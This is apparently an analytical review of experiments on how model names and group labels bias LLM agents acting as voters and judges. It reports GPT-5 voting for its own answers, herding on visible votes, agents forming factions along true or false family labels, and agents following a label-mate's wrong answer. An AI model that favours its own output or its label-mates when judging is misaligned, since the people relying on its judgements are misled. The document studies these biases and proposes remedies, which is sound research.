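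Tian and colleagues did not report accuracy for each ballot, so it is unknown whether the names improved the group's decisions. The group scored 87.4% overall on these questions. There is little reason to expect a gain from electing GPT-5 more often based on its accuracy alone, because by itself it solved 84.8% of the questions, slightly fewer than Gemini (85.9%) and Grok (85.4%). At least on this benchmark, a voter who knew only the names would have reason to move votes from Claude (68.2%) to any of the other three, but not from Grok to GPT-5.

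The effect on accuracy could be small. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5% of the questions (about 189), and the group got about 173 right, so better voting could have added at most about 16 correct answers. The agents will also often have chosen the same option, and then the score is the same whichever agent's version wins.

### Visible votes and herding

Showing the running vote had a separate effect. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the questions when votes were hidden and 67.8% when they were visible. That answer has some advantage even when votes are hidden, because the first vote counts towards the total and an answer that convinces one agent is likely to convince others. Visibility seems to explain the additional 13.7 points.

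Tian and colleagues call this herding. In their logs, one agent justified its choice by noting that an answer "has already received the majority of votes". Another inferred from Agent 2's lead that it probably had the best answer. A majority is good evidence when each vote reflects a separate judgement. But if the second voter copies the first, the third sees two votes that reflect only one judgement, and an early mistake becomes hard to reverse.

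Copying may not be the whole explanation. Later voters could see earlier voters' reasons as well as their choices, and might have found those reasons persuasive. Repeating the experiment with only the vote counts visible would separate copying from persuasion.

GPT-5 again had the largest change. When its answer received the first vote, it won 40.0% of the time with votes hidden and 80.0% with votes visible. The increases for the other three agents ranged from 8.8 to 17.0 points. GPT-5's name can't explain its increase, because the answers still carried neutral handles. The paper doesn't give the number of first votes each agent received, so the doubling may be based on few cases.

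### Why GPT-5 voted for itself without names

GPT-5 already gave itself 81.0% of its votes when the ballot showed only neutral handles. If those handles hid authorship, as Tian and colleagues argue, GPT-5 must have judged its own answer the best most of the time.

The other agents often did not share GPT-5's preference for its own answers. GPT-5 won 29.8% of the questions on the anonymous ballot, so on at least 51% of them it voted for its own answer and another agent won. Ties could account for at most 14 percentage points of that, so GPT-5 voted for itself and lost outright on at least 37% of the questions. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 was biased, because the other agents could also vote for themselves, and a good answer can lose when its three competitors favor their own.

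Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used a measure that deals with this problem. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. For the answer by model $j$ to question $q$, the measure is

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj},$$

where $J$ is the number of judges and $r_{kqj}$ is the place judge $k$ gives the answer, with 1 the best. If the seven outside judges place an answer fourth on average and its own author places it third, $D_{jq}$ is 1. A strong answer doesn't raise the score by itself, because everyone is ranking the same text. The average was 1.22 places with the names hidden, so a preference for one's own text can exist without any label. The same calculation on the votes of Tian and colleagues would need full rankings, or at least a record of how often the other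 agents chose GPT-5's answer over one another's.

The restart rule could also explain self-voting, without any bias. An agent that finds a competitor's argument convincing can vote for the competitor or post a revised answer of its own. In one published case, about the distance to a quasar, Claude started with 6 gigaparsecs, saw that the other agents disagreed, checked their methods and changed its answer to the correct 8. If Claude then voted for its revised answer, the count would record a self-vote even though Claude had just corrected itself with its peers' help. Self-voting in this protocol therefore differs from the obstinacy in debate experiments, where an agent repeats its previous answer after a disagreement.

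GPT-5 may also have known which answer was its own, if it could still read what it had posted. The formal description in the paper's appendix doesn't specify whether the voter's history contains the answer it posted, or whether the prompt gives an agent its own name, such as agent3. With either piece of information, an agent could find its own answer on the ballot without recognising its style.

Without such information, style could still matter. GPT-5 might recognise its own writing, or it might just prefer answers written in its style. Giving the finished ballot to a fresh copy of GPT-5 that had never seen the question could help distinguish these explanations. If the copy chose GPT-5's answer as often as the original agent did, the cause would have to be the text's quality or style. If it chose that answer much less often, that would suggest the original agent's history was the cause.

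Some evidence suggests that agents reward answers that look thorough. One question asked how many of six stars a certain spectrograph could detect in an hour. Claude correctly answered two, because the bright star Canopus would overload the detector. The other three agents answered three, and the group elected Gemini's answer. The published reason for the choice cites Gemini's answer for "the most accurate and comprehensive reasoning" and credits Gemini with noticing the problem with Canopus, but according to Tian and colleagues, Gemini had missed it.

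GPT-5 cast 81.0% of its votes for itself on the anonymous ballot, which, whatever the cause, left limited room for names to increase that share. On the identified ballot, its votes for others fell from 19.0% to 11.6%, a drop of nearly two-fifths. The effect might be larger in a group whose anonymous ballot really did hide authorship.

### False names before a single judge

Tian and colleagues never swapped the names, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the name "GPT-5" from the qualities of GPT-5's answers. Experiments with false labels can do this, and the simplest ones use a single judge who reads fixed texts and takes no part in a discussion. (False names in groups that interact raise further problems, which the experiments on model families deal with.)

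In the blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues, the name "Claude" attracted votes from every judge. When the labels were true, all three models chose Claude's posts most often, 54% to 60% of the time. Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% of the time when they carried its name. When the same posts were labelled "Claude", Gemini picked them 51.4% of the time. ChatGPT's votes for itself also fell slightly, from 50% without names to 44.7% with them. Only Claude voted for itself more often when it could see the names.

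So a name with a good reputation can draw votes away from a judge's own text. GPT-5 may therefore have favoured its own name on the identified ballot either because the name was its own or because "GPT-5" sounded like the best model on the list. The experiment with blog posts is too small to show which names have the better reputation in general. Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies, but the OpenAI model that judged the posts was ChatGPT-4o, not GPT-5.

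The blog post results also suggest that names affect votes more than ratings. The same judges scored the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. False labels changed those scores by at most 12 percentage points, but changed the votes by up to 50. A judge who thinks two posts are almost equally good still has to pick one, so a slight preference for a name can decide the vote, as it can in elections among agents.

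Isolating the effect of ownership requires removing the models' reputations, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 story ingredients, such as a character or an event. Every ingredient was a ready-made sentence, so the selections contained none of the models' own writing. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale, first without labels. Next, Chae and colleagues paired one of each judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge rated each selection in the pair twice more, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model".

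A judge's own selections averaged 4.92 when labelled as its own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's. Selections from other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same two labels. Scores were therefore about 0.43 points higher under the "own" label, and the true origin made practically no difference. All ten judges favoured the "own" label, but in different ways. Compared with its scores without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections labelled as its own higher and the rest about the same. GPT-5.5 rated selections labelled as its own about the same and lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's by 0.34 points.

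This is good evidence that ownership can matter without a famous name. The story task is unusual, but Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten to even out the style. The "own" label again raised the overall score, by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so judges didn't rate their "own" proposals higher on every criterion.

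A model name works as a label of ownership only if the voter can identify the name as its own, which it may not be able to do. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to attach one of two model names to each of a list of good and bad words. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o answered in favour of "GPT" over "Gemini" 98% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure was 53% through the programming interface that developers use. The website gave the model standing instructions that identified it as ChatGPT, and the programming interface did not. When asked which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered Claude 2.0.

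Lehr and colleagues then used this gap to change what the models were told about themselves. Adding one line that identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT raised its preference for "GPT" back to 94%. A line telling it that it was Gemini lowered that preference to 0.2%, so it almost always favoured "Gemini". The preference followed the assigned identity in nearly all comparisons.

Word association is quite different from choosing between answers, and the effect shrank when the task became more realistic. GPT-4o rated a job candidate who had praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and one who had praised Gemini at 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the second candidate higher, by 5.12 to 5.05. Lehr and colleagues did not have models vote on texts under different authors' names, but their results suggest that the effect of a name on a ballot may depend on what the voter's prompt says about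 which model it is. Tian and colleagues' description of the voting system doesn't mention any such statement, so it's uncertain whether GPT-5 could have recognised "GPT-5" as itself.

### When a model's own name does little or lowers its score

Several experiments found no increase in self-preference when judges saw model names. Ansari and colleagues showed the true names to their eight judges on 200 of the medical questions, and the average advantage for a judge's own answer fell slightly, by 0.094 places. In *Structured but Fragile*, the study of strategies for defending computer systems, each of four judges saw another model's strategy labeled with the judge's own name. The mean and median changes in the strategy's score, compared with neutral names, were both zero.

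An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), found that real names increased self-preference on average among the smaller models and reduced it among those with more than 100 billion parameters. The large models also became more inclined to choose an answer for its position in the list, which may explain the reduction.

A model's name can even count against a text when the model is told that it wrote the text itself. Three of the four models tested by Germani and Spitale agreed slightly less with statements when told they had written them. For example, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 50% agreement when no source was named, but 0% when told it had written the statement, with the explanation that the position contradicted the One-China policy. The name seems to have created an expectation about what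 a Chinese model should say, which helps explain the lower agreement. On the origin of COVID-19, by contrast, Mistral agreed more with statements labelled as its own (98.3%) than with those labelled as another model's (about 95%).

These ratings measure agreement with an opinion, not the quality of an answer. On a ballot of physics solutions, a name suggests little about opinions and perhaps more about skill. These differences make it hard to predict how names will affect judgements in a new setting, and I would be wary of treating the rise in GPT-5's self-voting as typical. The false-label experiments support the weaker conclusion that names can change judgements of identical content, in a direction that depends on the judge, the name and the task.

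An experimenter could swap the names on the ballot and also tell some voters that they were a different model. That would help show whether a name affected votes because it was the voter's own or because of the model's reputation.

### Anonymous peer ranking in practice

Some developers already hide the names, though these questions remain unsettled. A well-known example is LLM Council, a small program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. According to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, the program sends a user's question to several models, asks them to review and rank one another's work, and has a "Chairman" model write the final response. Karpathy explains in the program's repository that the answers are anonymised for ranking so that the models can't play favourites.

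That precaution is sensible, but Karpathy did not present it as tested. VentureBeat reported that he wrote the program over a weekend, largely with AI assistance, and announced that he wouldn't support it. If the chairman sees the models' names next to their answers, a preference for one of them could still affect the final response, even after a blind ranking.

Hiding names also does little to reduce self-voting if agents vote for themselves anyway, as GPT-5 does. A more direct remedy is to exclude each agent's opinion of its own answer. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, in which 12 models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. On a separate set of questions with known answers, the scores that models received from their peers had a correlation of 0.90 with their accuracy, compared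 with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves.

Margalit and colleagues also compared scores with the names shown and hidden. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so the names still mattered even with self-ratings removed. The order of the answers may matter too. When it was fixed, the model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random, but only one model occupied that slot, so the effect could be specific to that model. Shuffling the answers separately for each voter is an easy way to guard against order effects.

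In a small election, a ban on self-votes would prevent the deadlock in which every agent votes for itself, but four agents could still split two against two. The ban also would not make agents neutral judges of each other, because an agent can improve its own rank by giving its competitors low scores, as Margalit and colleagues point out.

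## Model-family labels and the formation of factions

In the election among GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and Claude, each model had one agent, so a model's name identified a single candidate. When several agents run on the same model, its name becomes a label for all of them. Del Giudice and colleagues tested how such labels affect groups that have to reach an agreement. The groups split along the labels, even when the labels were false, and took longer to decide.

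### Two games and four kinds of label

In the Leader Election game, a candidate needs three quarters of the votes, or seven in a group of nine, nine in a group of 12 and 19 in a group of 25. Agents may vote for themselves, but no model family is large enough to elect a leader alone. With three families of three agents each, a winner needs votes from every family.

In Exclusion, every remaining agent votes each round to remove one other agent. The agent with the most votes leaves if at least two thirds of the group (rounded down) named it, so removing an agent from a group of twelve takes eight votes. The group wins if it shrinks to a target size within 20 rounds, as in Leader Election, or 30 rounds for groups of 25. Del Giudice and colleagues set the target to the size of the smallest family, so a group with three families of three must shrink to three agents.

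In both games, each agent sends its ballot and message to two peers per round and sees only what other agents send it, except in Exclusion, where the prompt also lists the previous round's vote totals.

The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Groups of nine agents included three families, groups of 12 included four, and groups of 25 included all five. Half of the experiments gave each family the same number of agents, and the other half used unequal numbers, such as four, three and two in a group of nine.

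The label appears in the first line of an agent's instructions and beside each name in its list of peers. There are four kinds:

- With no label, the agent reads that it is "agent_3, an agent", and its peers are plain numbers.
- With a true label, it reads that it is "a Gpt agent", say, and sees "agent_0 (Qwen)" in the list.
- With shuffled labels, every agent carries the name of a family other than its own.
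- With colour labels, words such as "teal" and "coral" replace the family names. These either match the families or cut across them.

The agent numbers stay visible throughout, so agents without labels can still tell their peers apart.

False labels are hard for the models to detect. Del Giudice and colleagues asked the models which family they belonged to. Without a label, the models named the right family in only 28 of 80 answers. When given a false label, they repeated it in 186 of 240 answers and named their true family in 26.

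### From ballots to a graph

To find out who sides with whom, Del Giudice and colleagues turn each game into an agreement graph, a network of arrows between agents. Suppose agent_1 sends its ballot to agent_2 in ten rounds, and agent_2's next ballot names the same candidate six times. The arrow from agent_1 to agent_2 then has a weight of 0.6. In general,

$$w(i \to j) = \frac{\text{times } j\text{'s next ballot matched the one } i \text{ sent}}{\text{times } i \text{ sent } j \text{ a ballot}}.$$

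The arrow from agent_2 back to agent_1 has its own weight. Dividing by the number of messages stops a pair of agents from scoring higher just because they talk more. A match doesn't prove that agent_1 persuaded agent_2, since agent_2 may have already supported that candidate.

The edge density ratio (EDR) compares pairs that share a label with pairs that don't:

$$\text{EDR} = \frac{d_W}{d_B},$$

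where $d_W$ is the average weight over all ordered pairs within a label and $d_B$ is the average over all ordered pairs across labels. A ratio of 1 means no preference for either. A higher ratio indicates homophily, which here means more contact or agreement with peers that carry the same label.

For example, a group of four might have two agents labelled Qwen and two labelled Gemma. In every round, each agent writes to its label-mate and to the same agent with the other label. After they exchange messages, label-mates' next ballots match 60% of the time, and those of agents with different labels match 40% of the time. Pairs that never exchange a message count as zero.

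| Pairs | Number | Number in contact | Weight if in contact | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Different label | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The EDR is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Among pairs in contact, the ratio is only 1.5. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the agents' choice of recipients, so the EDR would still be 2 if outsiders matched as often as label-mates. Del Giudice and colleagues count both contact and agreement as homophily, so a high EDR alone doesn't show that agents find their label-mates more convincing.

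A group can show homophily without splitting into camps, so a second measure looks at the group as a whole. A standard algorithm called Louvain sorts the agents into communities, with many matching ballots inside each community and few between them. It works without the labels. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then scores how closely the communities match the label groups:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{I_{\max} - E[I]}.$$

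$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much an agent's community reveals about its label. $E[I]$ is its expected value for random communities of the same sizes, and $I_{\max}$ is its value for a perfect match. In the toy group, the two Qwen agents would form one community and the two Gemma agents the other, for an AMI of 1. If each community held one Qwen and one Gemma agent, $I$ would be zero and the AMI would be −0.5. This is because a random split into pairs matches the labels one time in three, so $E[I]$ is a third of $I_{\max}$. An AMI near zero means that the communities match the labels about as well as random ones would.

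Del Giudice and colleagues call a group factional only if both the EDR and the AMI exceed chance, and they apply two significance tests to each measure. They ran every configuration of the two games 50 times.

### Factions follow the displayed label

All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family labels showed factionalism, and none of the 12 without labels did. The table gives the range of AMI across group sizes. Del Giudice and colleagues repeated the test with groups of nine and 12 on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions from the earlier sections, and the last column gives those results.

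| Labels, and the groups they are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; true families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True families; same | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled families; displayed label | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Shuffled families; true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 | 0.07–0.17 |
| Shuffled colours; displayed colour | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 | – |

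When labels are shuffled, a GPT-OSS agent and a Qwen agent that are both labelled "Gemma" tend to end up in the same camp. In the two games, the communities matched the agents' true families well enough to count as factional in only two experiments, both with families of four, three and two agents. Those matches are an artefact of the shuffling. With those family sizes, giving every agent a false label always puts all members of at least one family under the same label, so the true and displayed groups overlap.

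Game length can't explain the difference in general. Labelled groups play for longer, which gives the algorithm more ballots for detecting communities. But in Exclusion with 25 agents, almost every game runs the full 30 rounds with or without labels, and the AMI was still at most 0.04 without labels and at least 0.55 with them.

In Exclusion, shuffled colours split the groups even more cleanly than shuffled family names, so labels don't need a reputation to have an effect. I would not call colours neutral here, though, because many games use them to mark teams, and the models' training data must contain plenty of examples.

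In Leader Election, true labels produced a higher AMI than shuffled ones in all six comparisons (e.g. 0.53 against 0.35 in balanced groups of nine). The AMI in groups of nine was also higher when colours matched the families. Running on the same model may therefore strengthen a faction once a label identifies its members, though it has almost no effect without a label.

To test whether one family was responsible for much of the effect, Del Giudice and colleagues repeated both games without Gemma, replacing it with Seed-OSS in groups of 12. The factions remained but were weaker. In balanced Leader Election groups of nine with true labels, the AMI was 0.27, compared with 0.53 in the main experiment. A quarter of the groups in the main experiment also had no Gemma agents, so the average for groups that included Gemma was probably around 0.6.

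### Similar text or the same tag

Copies of a model write alike, so agents might side with text that resembles their own, regardless of the label. Del Giudice and colleagues tested this with a stylistic score, the log-probability per character that the reader's model assigns to a peer's message. Messages from the reader's own family scored higher than others, but by at most 0.07 natural-log units per character.

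They describe this gap as small, but 0.07 per character adds up to 14 over a 200-character message, which makes the message more than a million times as probable. The text therefore contains a lot of information about which family wrote it. The better argument against style as the cause is that the gap was also present without labels, when no factions formed. When the labels were shuffled, agents formed factions by displayed name, even though the gap still depended on the true model.

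The adoption score measures how ready an agent is to copy a peer's vote. Del Giudice and colleagues took the exact prompt an agent had read before answering, added a peer's vote (such as "VOTE: agent_4"), and measured the log-probability per token that the agent's model assigned to the vote. For GPT-OSS in balanced Leader Election groups of 12, votes from same-group peers scored 0.10 higher than votes from others without labels and 0.23 higher with true labels. The 0.23 gap means same-group votes got about 26% more probability per token. With shuffled labels, the gap was 0.16 when they grouped peers by displayed label and 0.06 when they used true family.

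So the label attracts votes in a way that similar writing does not, but the strength of this effect varies a good deal. In Exclusion with true labels, GPT-OSS showed no preference for its own family's votes, with gaps of −0.07 in balanced groups and 0.00 in unbalanced ones.

The adoption score also doesn't separate the label's direct effect from the effect of the conversation it sets off. By the time an agent votes, its prompt may contain several messages from agents with the same label arguing for their candidate. Switching the labels in a saved prompt without changing the messages would show how much the label contributes by itself. Batra and colleagues used a similar swap to study labels that mark text as an agent's own or a peer's.

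### What the labels cost

The next table compares groups without labels (first figure) with groups that saw true family labels (second figure).

| Task and group size | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
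| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

With labels, Leader Election took about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens. Rounds increased less in Exclusion, partly because the games already ran close to the limit, but labelled groups of 12 succeeded 0.61 times as often as unlabelled ones. With 25 agents, Exclusion was nearly impossible under any condition, with eight of 100 unlabelled groups and none of the labelled groups succeeding.

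A group with labels can easily deadlock because no faction has enough votes to win alone. In a published excerpt from a Leader Election game with shuffled labels, 12 agents were still divided in the ninth round. A Qwen model labelled "Gpt" switched to a Gpt candidate, saying that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Another Qwen model, labelled "Nemotron", voted for itself and offered to be the neutral alternative to the two larger camps.

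In the groups of 12, between 32% and 62% of messages named a model family when true or shuffled labels were visible, and none did without labels. In balanced groups, agents talked more about coordination under shuffled labels than under true ones. In Exclusion, for example, the word "team" appeared 440 times with shuffled labels and 310 times with true ones.

Only the labels differed, so they must have caused both the factions and the delays. It is less certain that the factions caused the delays. Shuffled labels produced weaker factions than true labels in Leader Election, and groups of nine also lost less time with shuffled labels (8.3 rounds rather than 9.8), which suggests a link. But factions were strongest in groups of nine, where success fell by only four points, and weakest in groups of 25, where it fell by 15. This may be because larger groups have more factions to bring together.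 A better test would be to compare games of the same size and label condition and see whether the more divided ones took longer.

On GPQA-Diamond, each agent gives an answer and casts a ballot, and the elected leader's answer becomes the group's. A group fails if its leader is wrong or if it elects no leader. Del Giudice and colleagues don't report the two kinds of failure separately, so the drop from 82% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that labels caused more groups to choose a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a GPT-OSS model labelled "Gemma" keeps the correct answer and backs another agent with the same answer and label, but the group never elects a leader.

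Their other example is about how many of six stars a spectrograph could detect, apparently the same question that Tian and colleagues discussed. A Qwen agent answered three but voted for another Qwen agent, which had answered two, because "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, the two Qwen agents it had contacted both sent it messages answering two, and it adopted their answer. The group then elected the agent that the first Qwen agent had voted for.

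Del Giudice and colleagues present this as the loss of a correct answer, but the correct answer is three in their answer key, while Tian and colleagues treated two as correct. Whether the group was worse off depends on which key is right. Either way, the example shows how a label can determine whom an agent consults and, through that, what it answers.

### Minimal groups among people

Experiments on people had already produced favouritism with labels just as empty as "teal" and "coral". The psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced these experiments to a wide audience in 1970 in the Scientific American article *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes the procedure. Experimenters sorted participants into two groups at random, supposedly on the basis of a trivial task. Each participant then divided money between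 two other people, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Participants did not interact during the task and could not award anything to themselves.

They still gave more to their own group. Many also cared more about the size of their group's lead than about how much it received. Such a person would, for example, choose 7 for their own group and 1 for the other over 12 and 11. Fairness also influenced the awards, so the favouritism was not absolute. The favouritism persisted even when experimenters told participants that the groups were random.

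One objection is that mentioning groups at all suggests to participants that the groups should matter. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' own reports showed no shared idea of what the experimenters expected. They also argued that, even if there were such a hint, one would still have to explain why it produces competition so much more easily than fairness.

The objection seems more serious for language models because developers train them to follow prompts. An agent that reads "You are agent_3, a teal agent" could reasonably treat the label as something to act on. Its training data may also include descriptions of Tajfel's experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B favoured its own group modestly in the classic version of the task, with an index of 0.22 to 0.25, but the index fell to between 0.13 and 0.15 in a modified version. In one version of the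 task, the model refused to divide anything in 23.8% of cases without a persona and in about 2% with one. Results that depend this much on wording are weak evidence of a general disposition.

The number of groups may matter too. In *The minimal group paradigm*, Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995) found no significant favouritism among people with three minimal groups instead of two, and suggested that two groups encourage a contrast between "us" and "them". They called the study preliminary. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents split with three, four and five labels, so either they divide more easily than people when there are more than two groups, or something besides favouritism also divides them.

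### Favouritism or a way to coordinate

The agents in these games have to agree on a name, which Tajfel's participants did not. Nine agents that know nothing about one another have no obvious reason to vote for one agent over another. "Vote for a fellow Qwen" gives three of them a shared plan, which they could follow without preferring Qwen. The factions could therefore be a by-product of agents trying to coordinate.

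That does not seem to be the whole explanation, however, because labels made the task slower. Unlabelled groups of nine elected a leader every time, in about seven rounds on average, so the agent numbers and messages were enough for them to agree on one. An agent might still use labels because they help it find its first allies, and discover only later that agents from other families have done the same.

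Experiments without a joint decision provide a more direct test, because agents in them can't use labels to coordinate. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, placed 20 agents in a simulation and gave them the meaningless tags "Kappa" and "Tilon". Each turn, an agent met a random partner and chose an action, such as a compliment, an offer to cooperate or a criticism, which raised or lowered its trust in that partner. Agents treated both groups alike when the tags were hidden, but all six models tested behaved better towards their own group when the tags were visible. The average change in trust was 0.011 to 0.054 higher for partners with the same tag. For comparison, a single compliment raised trust by 0.15. The prompts also showed each agent its accumulated trust in its peers, so early friendly actions could have led to more of them, which could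 explain some of the difference.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, also removed the interaction. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.4% when the model and its peers all belonged to "Group Blue" and fell to 4.2% when the peers belonged to "Group Green". When the labels named model families, the rates were 16.4% for peers from the same family and 6.9% for peers from a different one, though the first was not significantly different from the baseline. The models mainly reacted to the labels by discounting the other group's answers.

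A correct answer from the other group could make models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. Averaged over the three kinds of label that Soffer and colleagues used, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when one peer from the other group gave the correct answer. A faction with a wrong answer might therefore be hard to correct from outside.

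At least in small models, favouritism thus occurs even without any need to coordinate, but it is fairly weak. When Soffer and colleagues let the models reason before answering, most of the group effects disappeared. With blue and green labels, the rates were 8.0% and 4.8%, against a baseline of 6.7%. The agents of Del Giudice and colleagues still formed clear factions, although they often reasoned at great length, with traces of up to 17,000 characters in the published excerpts. Reasoning can help a model find the right answer to an exam question, but Leader Election has no right answer. The cost of favouritism also matters. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a bare label had a large effect when giving points was free and a small one when it was costly, and an agent loses nothing directly by voting for another with the same label.

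Labels have additional uses when agents vote to exclude one another. The game ends when the number of remaining agents equals the size of the smallest family, so in a group of nine with three families of three, the survivors could all be from one family. The first removal takes six votes, the combined total of two families. An agent that reads these numbers alongside a list of three labelled families could easily come to see the game as a contest between teams. In one excerpt from a game with 12 agents, a GPT-OSS model proposed removing an agent labelled "Gpt" because doing so would cut that family to two members and leave the others at three.

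A simple rule of sparing one's own label would also raise the EDR, even with no coordination at all. Suppose each agent in a balanced group of nine votes for a random agent with a different label. Two agents that share a label choose from the same six targets, so their votes match with a probability of 1/6. Two agents with different labels have only three targets in common, and their votes match with a probability of

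$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

If all pairs were in contact, the EDR would be 2. The observed value for such groups with true labels was 4.72, so besides sparing label-mates, agents must also have contacted them more often or agreed with them on a target. But this rule alone could explain part of the strong clustering in Exclusion.

Del Giudice and colleagues call both games "no-stakes" because agents receive no private rewards, but the prompts are less neutral than that suggests. In Leader Election, the prompts describe a leader who will speak for the group, relay orders, and be the group's only direct channel to humans. An agent could see an advantage in having a representative from its own model family. In Exclusion, the prompt tells each agent that "You WIN" if the group shrinks enough, without specifying whether removed agents also win.

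I think a mild preference for one's own label starts the split, and the need to gather votes turns it into factions. The GPQA-Diamond results fit this, because agents there could have backed whoever had the best answer, yet the AMI was still 0.28 to 0.40 with true labels. But several agents often hold the same answer, and agents may use the label only to choose among them. An experiment could separate the explanations by showing agents their peers' labels but not their own. They could still agree to elect "a Qwen", but they would have no group of their own to favour.

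### Who should know which model is which

Del Giudice and colleagues propose that agents should see descriptions of one another's task-relevant abilities, but not one another's model families. The orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks and passes messages between agents, would keep the family information for routing, debugging and accountability. Hiding the labels has no downside in these games, because family names don't help agents find a good leader.

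The evidence is narrower than the proposal because it comes from small open-weight models exchanging text in games built for the study. Even the GPQA-Diamond test used the rules of Leader Election. The experiments did not test closed frontier models or agents that do practical work over many hours. The first line of each prompt also tells the agent its model family ("a Gpt agent"), and a name the agent came across by accident could have a smaller effect.

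Keeping the names with the orchestrator also takes some care. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces how model names pass through a system in which several models assess political texts. The agents that argued over a text received the fact-checker's output with its model's name attached, and their own names went to the supervisor with their output. The supervisor was a fixed rule that took the median score, so the names couldn't influence it. A supervisor or orchestrator that is a language model and also judges the answers could favour certain names, as the agents do.

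The suggested descriptions of abilities could also divide a group. If four agents are labelled "coder" and four "reviewer", they share tags just as agents labelled "teal" and "coral" do, and Del Giudice and colleagues did not test whether such groups stay united. Unique numbers look safer, because every agent had one in all the experiments and the groups that saw only these numbers did not split.

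## Remembered handles, secret ballots and named targets

Unique numbers did not divide the groups in the faction experiments, but a number can acquire a reputation once agents keep a record of what its holder has done. In a group decision, agents may also learn who wrote an answer, whose past conduct they are rewarding, how each member voted and who will lose from the result, and hiding one of these does not hide the others.

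### A record attached to a handle

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen sorted eight agents, called A1 to A8, into two groups with arbitrary names such as "Blue" and "Gold". For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between two peers, one from each group. Each allocation went into the logs of the three agents involved, along with their groups. For example, A3's log might show that A7, a Blue agent, gave it 4 points and gave A2, also Blue, the other 6. By the end, each agent's log held about 30 allocations.

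Chen then asked each agent to make a series of decisions about two candidates, with a separate call for each decision. In the stake task, the agent can also keep points for itself, so giving points away reduces its own total. Favouritism is the number of points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the number given to the other group's candidate. An agent that keeps 2 points, gives 7 to its group-mate and gives 1 to the outsider has a favouritism score of 7 − 1 = 6.

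When giving had a cost, the history mattered more than the label. On GPT-4.1-mini, a visible label alone raised favouritism by 1.84 points, and ten rounds of history added another 3.77 (95% interval 2.95 to 4.59). Among the 15 OpenAI models in the main experiment, the history added about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 models and less than one point for three.

The history also affected how agents treated strangers. Chen introduced two new agents whose only log entry gave their groups and stated that they had not yet interacted with anyone. On GPT-4.1-mini, the history raised favouritism towards the stranger from the agent's own group by 3.49 points (2.43 to 4.56), almost as much as towards a familiar peer. The effect extended to strangers in 13 of the 15 models.

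Agents still showed favouritism when the labels were hidden but the candidates kept their handles, because an agent could look up "A2" in its log and find that candidate's group. When Chen gave the same two candidates new random handles, keeping the labels hidden and the log unchanged, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one of three Claude models in a smaller repeat of the experiment, it fell from 6.58 points to 0.11.

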